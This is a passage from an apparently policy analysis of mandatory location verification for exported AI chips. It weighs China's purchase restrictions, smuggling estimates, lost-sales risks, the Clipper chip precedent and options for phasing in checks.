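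A wish to protect Chinese chipmakers better explains the timing of China's purchase restrictions. Washington relaxed its export limits in July and December 2025, and both times Chinese officials restricted purchases within weeks. A government that wants to reserve customers for its own industry has little need to limit imports while a foreign ban keeps them out, but has to do so once the ban ends.

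Beijing's conditions also suit an industrial policy. According to the July reports, officials would let companies buy H200s for training models but wanted them to use Chinese chips first for inference, which means running finished models. Chinese chips compete best at inference. The analysts in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) described the approvals as temporary relief for a training bottleneck and said self-sufficiency was still the goal. Tang and Tran mention reports that Beijing has tied some approvals to purchases of Chinese chips in a ratio of 70 to 30. None of these conditions would protect a company from a backdoor, since an H200 used for training could leak a valuable model as easily as one used for inference.

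Beijing has been willing to leave the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong idle while Chinese companies are short of chips. Those H200s have more than two thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei is expected to produce in 2026.

The RTX PRO 5500 is the doubtful case. A weaker American card should compete directly with Huawei's chips, so we would expect a government protecting its own chipmakers to block it, as the regulator blocked the RTX Pro 6000D a year earlier. Yet the three companies evidently thought they had a good chance of receiving the new cards. Beijing may have relaxed because the shortage worsened, or it may still stop the deliveries. Blocking the RTX Pro 6000D also cost Nvidia less than it first seems. Several companies had planned to order tens of thousands of the cards, while JPMorgan expected Nvidia to make about 1.5 million in half a year. The Standard's *Nvidia's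 new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favour with major firms* describes demand as tepid even before the block.

China may once have won a better offer by refusing weaker chips. It turned away the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D in August and September 2025, and by December Washington was offering the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20. The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases* notes that the September order came just after China had accused Nvidia of breaking competition law. Jensen Huang said at the time that the two governments had "larger agendas to work out", according to Reuters' *China Blocks Nvidia AI Chip Purchases* (2025). But if Beijing had been holding out for a better chip, it would be expected to accept the H200. Instead, it kept nearly all H200s out for another eight months, and Washington has not responded by offering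 Blackwell data-centre chips.

American bans and remarks explain the long trend in Chinese policy better than they explain individual decisions. Reuters attributes Beijing's pressure on companies to successive American restrictions, and years of bans would give any government a reason to seek its own supply. Over shorter periods, however, Chinese limits have followed American concessions. Remarks by American politicians still mattered in July 2025, because they gave the Chinese regulator something to cite. Beijing could similarly use a tracking law to justify limits it wanted for other reasons. This might bring a decision forward by some months without changing the general direction of policy.

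Tang and Tran found that H200 sales did not appear to alter China's push for self-reliance, and expected the imports to fill a gap temporarily while Chinese production grew. When the Institute for Security and Technology published their finding in February 2026, the policy was only a month old and few chips had arrived, but Beijing's later decisions support it.

This finding weakens both Nvidia's argument that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and the objection that tracking would push buyers towards Chinese chips. If allowing hundreds of thousands of powerful chips into China does not noticeably slow the move to domestic hardware, a location check on such chips is unlikely to speed it up much.

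### Whether more demand can produce more Chinese chips

Huawei cannot meet demand even in China, mainly because it lacks fast memory. If distrust of tracking had sent all $2.4 billion of Nvidia's quarterly H200 sales to Huawei, the money would have paid for 120,000 Ascend 950DTs at the $20,000 each that Epoch AI assumes. Those chips would have the computing power of about 61,000 H100s, or 7 per cent of Huawei's expected computing output for the year. Huawei has no such chips to spare, so in the short run the extra demand would mostly raise prices and lengthen waiting times.

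If Beijing's purchase ratio means that companies must buy seven Chinese chips for every three American ones, the 400,000 H200s approved in January would have required them to buy about 930,000 Chinese chips. That is over 60 per cent of the 1.5 million that Huawei is expected to make this year. A tracking requirement that discouraged H200 purchases would therefore also reduce the number of Chinese chips that companies had to buy, although Huawei could probably sell them to other customers.

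Extra demand matters more for software. A programmer can adapt a model to Ascend chips without a new factory, and the work makes the next chip easier to use. Buyers who expect American chips to become less trustworthy or harder to get have a reason to do this work early, even if they still run most of their models on Nvidia hardware. Nvidia would lose no sales at first, and would notice the change when Chinese output rose and customers found they could switch easily.

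Investment would take longer to raise Chinese output. Higher profits could help Huawei pay for chip design, and firm orders could persuade memory companies to build plants. However, the memory maker CXMT was already expected to increase its output of high-bandwidth memory twentyfold between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028. Tracking would add to Chinese output only if it led to investment beyond those plans, and new plants would still need equipment that US export controls make hard to buy. A lasting loss of trust could therefore matter more around 2030, when memory may no longer limit Huawei's output.

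Tracking could also increase demand for Chinese chips by reducing smuggling, even if it made no one more suspicious. If checks halved smuggling, Chinese developers would lose about 240,000 H100 equivalents a year at the 2025 rate. To replace them, they would need about 470,000 Ascend 950s, nearly half of Huawei's production of that model in 2026. Some would turn to Huawei and others would rent chips abroad. Any successful export control creates this demand. Supporters of the controls accept it because Chinese developers have less computing power in the meantime.

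### Buyers outside China

Most of the chips a tracking law would cover are going to third countries, so customers there matter more to the fifth premise than Chinese customers do. CSIS thinks tracking could make governments and companies in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe look for alternatives. It supports this with comparisons and cites no chip order cancelled because of tracking. One comparison is with the F-35, an American fighter jet that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because they fear American control through its software.

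The comparison shows that allies care about such control. But rising costs and a wish for independence also influenced those governments, and controlling a fighter's software gives a supplier much more power than estimating a chip's location. A kill switch in AI chips would be a closer comparison. Air forces can also choose among several other modern fighters, while a company that wants to train large models has few good substitutes for Nvidia's chips.

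CSIS suggests that French, German, Dutch and Israeli companies could gain from any distrust. Their gains would reduce the American share without strengthening China. But their chips might still fall under American export controls, since the foreign direct product rule covers many chips made abroad with American technology, and would then need the same location check.

One seller's reaction suggests that licences worry honest businesses in South-East Asia more than tracking does. Richard Rudometkin, the reseller who was willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence, was more worried about the November 2026 licence rules. He told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance", and feared that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". His company earns money when chips ship, so he may mind tracking less than the neoclouds that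 have to run the tracked chips.

Nvidia announced its rule for foreign neoclouds on 30 November, too recently to have affected their purchases. The next orders from neoclouds in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand will be a better test than their first comments. If they dislike the rule but keep buying from Nvidia, tracking will have raised distrust without changing purchases. A move to AMD would hurt Nvidia but would not reduce the American share. Only a move to a supplier outside American control would fully support the claim that tracking backfires.

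Large buyers could not easily switch to Chinese chips. A Gulf state or an Indian company that wanted 100,000 of Nvidia's B300s would need about 675,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs to match their peak speed on four-bit calculations. That is over 60 per cent of the Ascend 950s that Huawei is expected to make in 2026. The buyer would also need more electricity and staff who knew Huawei's software. Even if Gulf and Indian buyers strongly objected to tracking, Huawei would still lack the chips to supply them.

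Small buyers have more choice. A university or ministry that wanted the equivalent of 1,000 B300s would need about 6,750 Ascends, which Huawei could deliver if Beijing thought the customer important enough. A ministry is also more likely than a commercial neocloud to care that a foreign government can count its chips. The first sales lost to tracking would therefore probably be a few government projects that matter more diplomatically than commercially.

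Sales lost because of tracking could become serious by 2030. Countries other than the United States and China have received about 18 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022. If they took the same share of Nvidia's expected output in 2028, they would get about 18 million H100 equivalents. If tracking drove away 5 per cent of those sales, or 900,000 H100 equivalents, Huawei would have to nearly double its expected production to replace them. Even if it managed this, the American share of world sales would fall by less than one percentage point. By 2030, in the optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei could supply such customers from a small part of its output, and American companies would lose far more sales to the same distrust.

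### Lost sales and faster approvals

The industry warns mainly about competitiveness. The technology trade group ITI said that tracking requirements could make American chip companies less competitive, and the Software & Information Industry Association raised similar concerns, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups told a House committee that the measures could "come at too great a cost", according to Transformer. These groups know their customers well, but their members would also bear the cost of compliance, and neither account estimates lost sales.

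Nvidia would lose little revenue if a few customers left while it could not supply all the others. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia may be able to fill only 5 to 10 per cent of the October orders for the RTX PRO 5500. By November the reported orders had reached $70 billion and the share that Nvidia could deliver had fallen to about 1 per cent, according to *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* (Tom's Hardware). If a customer left over tracking, Nvidia could sell those cards to another customer in the queue. It would lose this protection in a slump, when it would have to compete for every order.

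The Center for AI Safety Action Fund agrees with the industry that American rules can push buyers towards Chinese technology. But it blames refused licences more than location checks, and it expects the checks to make more exports possible. Companies that sell tracking technology have a commercial interest in claiming that the checks will allow more exports.

Suppose that buyers in one country want $10 billion of chips a year and that BIS blocks $2 billion of those orders because it cannot rule out diversion. If location checks let BIS approve half of the blocked orders, that would add $1 billion in exports. The checks would then reduce total sales only if they drove away more than an eighth of the $8 billion that BIS already allowed. If they led to no new approvals, any lost sale would reduce the total.

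The November 2026 regulation makes the promise of faster approval more valuable, because exporters now need licences for five more countries. Faster decisions could save buyers in those countries months, but wouldn't help buyers who need no licence. However, neither Nvidia's rule nor the Chip Security Act guarantees that tracked chips will get approval sooner. CSIS proposes a voluntary version in which companies that verify where their chips are get easier access to American technology. Buyers who object to tracking could then accept a slower licence instead, so fewer would have reason to switch to Chinese chips. Smugglers would also refuse tracking, so BIS would have to treat untracked orders with more suspicion than it does now.

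## Acting now, waiting for a review, or acting in stages

The best option is probably to start location checks within months in the countries with the highest risk of smuggling, and extend them once they have proved reliable. Each year without checks could add about 280,000 smuggled chips that a later rule would not cover. Until about 2028, any extra Chinese chips that result from a requirement are unlikely to cancel its gains, provided it prevents at least a modest share of smuggling. A review could improve the checks, but reviewers would learn most from data centres already using them.

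Congress may decide very soon. On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). If Congress passes them, the Commerce Department will have up to a year to write its rule and considerable freedom over where to start, so it will have to weigh the same options.

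### When a useful measure is also urgent

Location checks could be worth requiring even if nothing were lost by waiting. The case for requiring them soon rests on the argument's second premise, that the Western share of AI computing will fall. That share will probably stay above 90 per cent until at least 2028, so the premise gives little reason to require the checks in 2027 rather than 2028.

A measure is urgent if waiting causes a loss that acting later cannot undo. A data centre in Germany that buys 10,000 B300s next spring could install location software a year later at about the same cost, so little would be lost by waiting. If a smuggler sent those chips to Shenzhen instead, a later rule would probably have no effect on them.

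### The cost of delay

The cost of delay is the number of chips exported without the feature that cannot get it later:

cost of delay = yearly exports × years of delay × share that cannot be retrofitted

Nvidia will sell about six million AI chips this year, and countries other than the United States and China have received about 18 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022. The table therefore assumes exports of one million chips a year. The shares are also assumptions.

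| Share that cannot be retrofitted | One year's delay | Two years' delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 100,000 chips | 200,000 chips |
| 50 per cent | 500,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
| 90 per cent | 900,000 chips | 1,800,000 chips |

The right share depends on the kind of check. Software can probably add an ordinary ping check to most recent chips, so the loss is mainly chips whose owners would refuse it. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers moved 280,000 chips to China in 2025, or 28 per cent of a million. Its range is 110,000 to 751,000, or 11 to 75 per cent.

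The 90 per cent row fits a stricter scheme that needs new hardware, such as Barnett's, because almost every chip sold before the redesign would lack that hardware. Major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years, according to Transformer. The urgent step for such a scheme is therefore to start the design work.

A smuggled chip may never receive even a software update. After two or three shell companies have handled it, Nvidia may not know who has it. The owner would also have to install the update and open a firewall, which would risk exposure and bring no benefit. Nvidia could withhold new drivers from chips without the update, but the owner could keep using the old drivers or copy new ones from a customer abroad.

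If a chip doesn't report its location, BIS can investigate only if someone recorded where it was supposed to be. Commerce could limit the harm from delay by registering every exported chip and its buyer before it chooses a verification method. The bill makes this register optional. Rehman argues it should be compulsory, because the records would help current enforcement and might later help verify a treaty.

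The table probably understates the harm from a second year of delay. If exports keep pace with worldwide sales of computing power, which have been growing 2.5-fold a year, exporters would ship 2.5 times as much computing power without required location verification in the second year as in the first. Chatham House also judges that the grey market is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it.

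However, location checks would not stop all smuggling, so 280,000 is an upper limit on the number of chips that starting a year earlier could keep from being smuggled at the 2025 rate. If the checks prevented a quarter of smuggling, delaying them by a year would allow about 70,000 more chips to be smuggled.

### How much extra Chinese output would cancel the gains

A requirement would backfire if it led China to produce more extra computing power than it kept smugglers from delivering. The break-even point is:

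extra Chinese output = yearly smuggling × share prevented

The 280,000 chips smuggled in 2025 equal about 480,000 H100s, because many were faster than an H100.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling without checks | 480,000 H100 equivalents a year | Sourced: from Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 |
| Lower figure for smuggling | 140,000 H100 equivalents a year | Sourced number of chips for 2024; assumed to be H100s |
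| Share of smuggling that checks prevent | 10, 25 or 50 per cent | Assumed |
| Chinese output without a requirement | 1.1 million H100 equivalents a year | Sourced: from Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 |

The lower figure comes from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which values those 140,000 chips at $5 billion to $7 billion. The percentages in brackets below compare each break-even point with Chinese output.

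| Share prevented | Break-even if 480,000 are smuggled | Break-even if 140,000 are smuggled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 48,000 (4%) | 14,000 (1%) |
| 25 per cent | 120,000 (11%) | 35,000 (3%) |
| 50 per cent | 240,000 (22%) | 70,000 (6%) |

If checks prevented a quarter of the higher estimate, for example, the requirement would have to cause China to make 120,000 H100 equivalents a year (about 235,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s) beyond what it already plans. American policy doesn't appear to change those plans much, as Tang and Tran found with the H200. A shortage of fast memory also makes a large increase unlikely before 2028, no matter how many customers tracking drives away.

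Whether the requirement is a net gain depends on the share of smuggling that location checks prevent. If they stopped half of the lower smuggling estimate, the requirement would break even at 70,000, but if they stopped a tenth of the higher estimate, it would break even at only 48,000. Nobody has measured this share, and Feldgoise thinks the deterrent effect can't be known. If the checks stopped almost no smuggling, even a slight increase in Chinese output would make the requirement a net loss.

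Some Chinese developers would also replace smuggled chips by renting chips abroad. If they replaced half of the lost computing power this way, every break-even figure would halve.

The balance could change by 2030. In the optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would be making 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents a year, and the largest break-even figure, 240,000, would be 1.3 to 2 per cent of that. Unless smuggling had also grown, a requirement that raised Huawei's output by 2 per cent would cancel even the best result in the table. The gains from a requirement would therefore come before the greatest risk of backfire, which favours starting early and reconsidering the rule around 2028.

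### What a review could gain

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups asked Congress for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before it legislated, as Transformer reports. Such a review could produce a tested standard, find security flaws and give foreign buyers time to examine the design.

Suppose a year's review would lead to a better check. Over the next five years, a check that started now would run for all five and the better one for four. If smuggling stayed constant, the better check would have to stop at least 25 per cent more smuggling each year than the earlier one to make up for the lost year, for example by stopping 25 per cent of smuggling instead of 20 per cent. But a ping check is mostly software, so Commerce could start with the simple version and replace it when the standard was ready, in which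 case waiting would not prevent any more smuggling.

Waiting is more valuable where a mistake can't be undone. If a bug in the location software let an attacker steal an AI model, fixing the bug would not undo the theft. Outside experts should therefore attack the software before millions of chips run it. Trust is also hard to recover, since a customer who has rewritten its programs for Huawei's chips may not return when the American rule improves.

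Some of the open questions need testing in real data centres. CSET puts location accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says about 50 miles. The difference hardly matters in Kuala Lumpur, which is far from China. How often correctly located chips would fail the check is more important.

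A useful test need not be very large. If one chip in 1,000 failed, a trial of 100,000 chips would produce about 100 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20 per cent. The estimate would be less precise if the failures clustered at a few sites. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, so its records could provide a first estimate within months if Nvidia shared them with BIS or an independent laboratory.

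The trade groups want the technology validated on worldwide fleets before any requirement, which would take much longer. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls the proposed review a delay tactic. It quotes David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, as saying companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable. That motive is weaker while Nvidia has more orders than chips, since it could sell the same chips to other buyers. But companies may still want to avoid compliance costs, and without a deadline they could keep finding new questions to study.

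Congress could prevent indefinite delay by setting a date when a basic requirement takes effect, even if the review is unfinished. Companies would then have a reason to help complete the review, because its results could lead to a replacement that suits them better.

### The precedent of the Clipper chip

Critics of location verification compare it to the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption device whose keys the US government could obtain. The project was defunct by 1996, and the only significant buyer of phones with the chip was the US Department of Justice.

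The chip was hard to trust because the government classified its encryption method, so outside researchers could not judge how strong it was. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw in the system for recovering keys. Each message carried a field that officials needed to find the key, and a 16-bit checksum to show that nobody had altered the field. The checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could quickly find a false field that passed. The user could then keep the encryption while preventing officials from recovering the key.

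A similar flaw in a location check would let a smuggled chip keep working while it appeared to be in Malaysia. This would defeat the purpose of the check, though it might not harm honest owners. The Clipper case therefore supports publishing the design and inviting attacks on it before the government relies on it. A review of a few months might be enough.

Critics also predicted that foreign companies would sell phones with strong encryption and no government keys, which resembles the fear that tracking will benefit Huawei. But buyers who disliked Clipper could use PGP, an encryption program that anyone could copy at almost no cost, whereas replacing tracked Nvidia chips takes factories, memory and electricity. The comparison will be closer if Huawei has millions of chips to spare around 2030.

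Unlike the Clipper chip, a ping check does not let officials read private messages. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that the check needs no new hardware.

### Five ways to proceed

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Senator Elizabeth Warren support **an immediate mandate for all exports**. Faisal reports that Warren told Scott's committee that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The American Security Fund and GeoComply urged Congress in February 2026 to pass the Chip Security Act. GeoComply sells location-verification technology and could profit from the law.

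The bill's first version allowed 180 days, which is tight but possible for a software check, since Transformer cites an estimate of as little as six months. The H100 demonstration used servers rented from Google's cloud, so BIS might not have to build its own network first. The main weakness is that any design error would affect every foreign customer at once.

The semiconductor trade groups propose **a review first**. Critics such as Tech Policy Press go further and argue that tracking creates more problems than it solves. If they are right, the review should be free to reject it. The main weakness of this option is that smuggling continues during the review, and the companies that would have to comply have little reason to finish quickly.

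**The requirement could apply only to countries at high risk of diversion.** BIS has already identified five such countries and requires licences for exports to them. Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS could make verification a condition of export, so it may not need the new law to start with these countries. They also recommend reserving costly site inspections for high-risk exports, but they don't propose limiting all verification to those countries.

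The main weakness is that smugglers can change routes. If four fifths of smuggled chips pass through the five countries and checks there would stop a quarter of them, China would lose 96,000 H100 equivalents a year. If smugglers rerouted half of those chips through other countries, the loss would fall to 48,000. Honest buyers in the region would also resent being singled out, as the reseller Richard Rudometkin told Martin.

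CSIS proposes a voluntary scheme that makes verification a condition of easier licences. Its main weakness is that BIS would have to examine unverified orders more strictly and decide verified ones faster, and Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as short of money and dependent on outdated technology. After Clipper failed, the government tried a similar bargain by relaxing export controls on encryption software that gave officials access to keys. Few companies had reason to accept, because strong encryption without such access was already spreading.

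**Company rules without a law.** The technology trade group ITI accepts voluntary checks but not a mandate. Nvidia has gone furthest, with its Fleet Intelligence rule for foreign neoclouds. Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that Nvidia also requires neoclouds to list their customers and each customer's needs before it allocates chips, and that it can take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. The threat of losing chips could discourage smugglers from using construction delays to explain missing ones, though Nvidia would struggle to reclaim chips already in China.

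The main weakness is that nobody outside Nvidia can hold it to these rules. Nvidia has not published the conditions for allocating chips, and Voltgrid News notes that the company gave no start date for the Fleet Intelligence requirement.

The table compares the options on the two calculations, using the 2025 rate of smuggling.

| Option | Cost of delay | Effect on the break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate mandate | Up to 140,000 smuggled chips if checks start in six months | Prevents the most smuggling but affects the most buyers |
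| Review first | Up to 280,000 more smuggled chips for each year of review | Prevents nothing during the review; may work better afterwards |
| High-risk countries only | Close to that of a mandate if smugglers keep their routes | Prevents less smuggling but affects far fewer buyers |
| Easier licences | High if BIS lets unverified orders through as before | Little backfire, because buyers can decline; may prevent little |
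| Company rules | Unknown, because Nvidia has given no start date | Little alarm about government control, but many buyers remain outside |

### Starting before the standard is final

CSET recommends that any government that decides to pursue location verification do so in stages. Regulators would first require checks but let each responsible company choose its method, so that industry could develop and test different ones. BIS would then either require the most suitable methods or continue to let companies choose. Honest mistakes would be easier to correct during the test period than under a fixed rule, and the tests would provide the evidence that the industry says is missing.

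Companies might use that freedom to choose the cheapest method. If they all submitted declarations, BIS would learn nothing about pings. To avoid this, it could require every large exporter to have a small sample of its chips answer pings during the trial. If a million chips were exported, a 5 per cent sample would be 50,000 chips, enough to show whether failures were rare or common.

Commerce could begin with licences for the five high-risk countries in early 2027 and run the test until the end of the year. If the bill becomes law this month, its general requirement would also be due by then, so the test need not delay it. The same package would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, so Chinese buyers would still have a strong reason to pay smugglers during the test.

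Some of the preparation should start immediately. CSET wants a BIS-certified third party to run the landmark servers, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS has no system for accrediting outside auditors. Creating one could take as long as writing the software. The register could start sooner, since it needs only serial numbers, buyers and delivery addresses.

Commerce should also decide before the trial what result would justify extending the checks. If one in 1,000 chips that were where they should be failed the check each year, a million exported chips would produce 1,000 false alarms, many of which companies could probably resolve by telephone or video. If one in 100 failed, there would be 10,000 false alarms, and an agency with BIS's resources could easily miss real smuggling among them.
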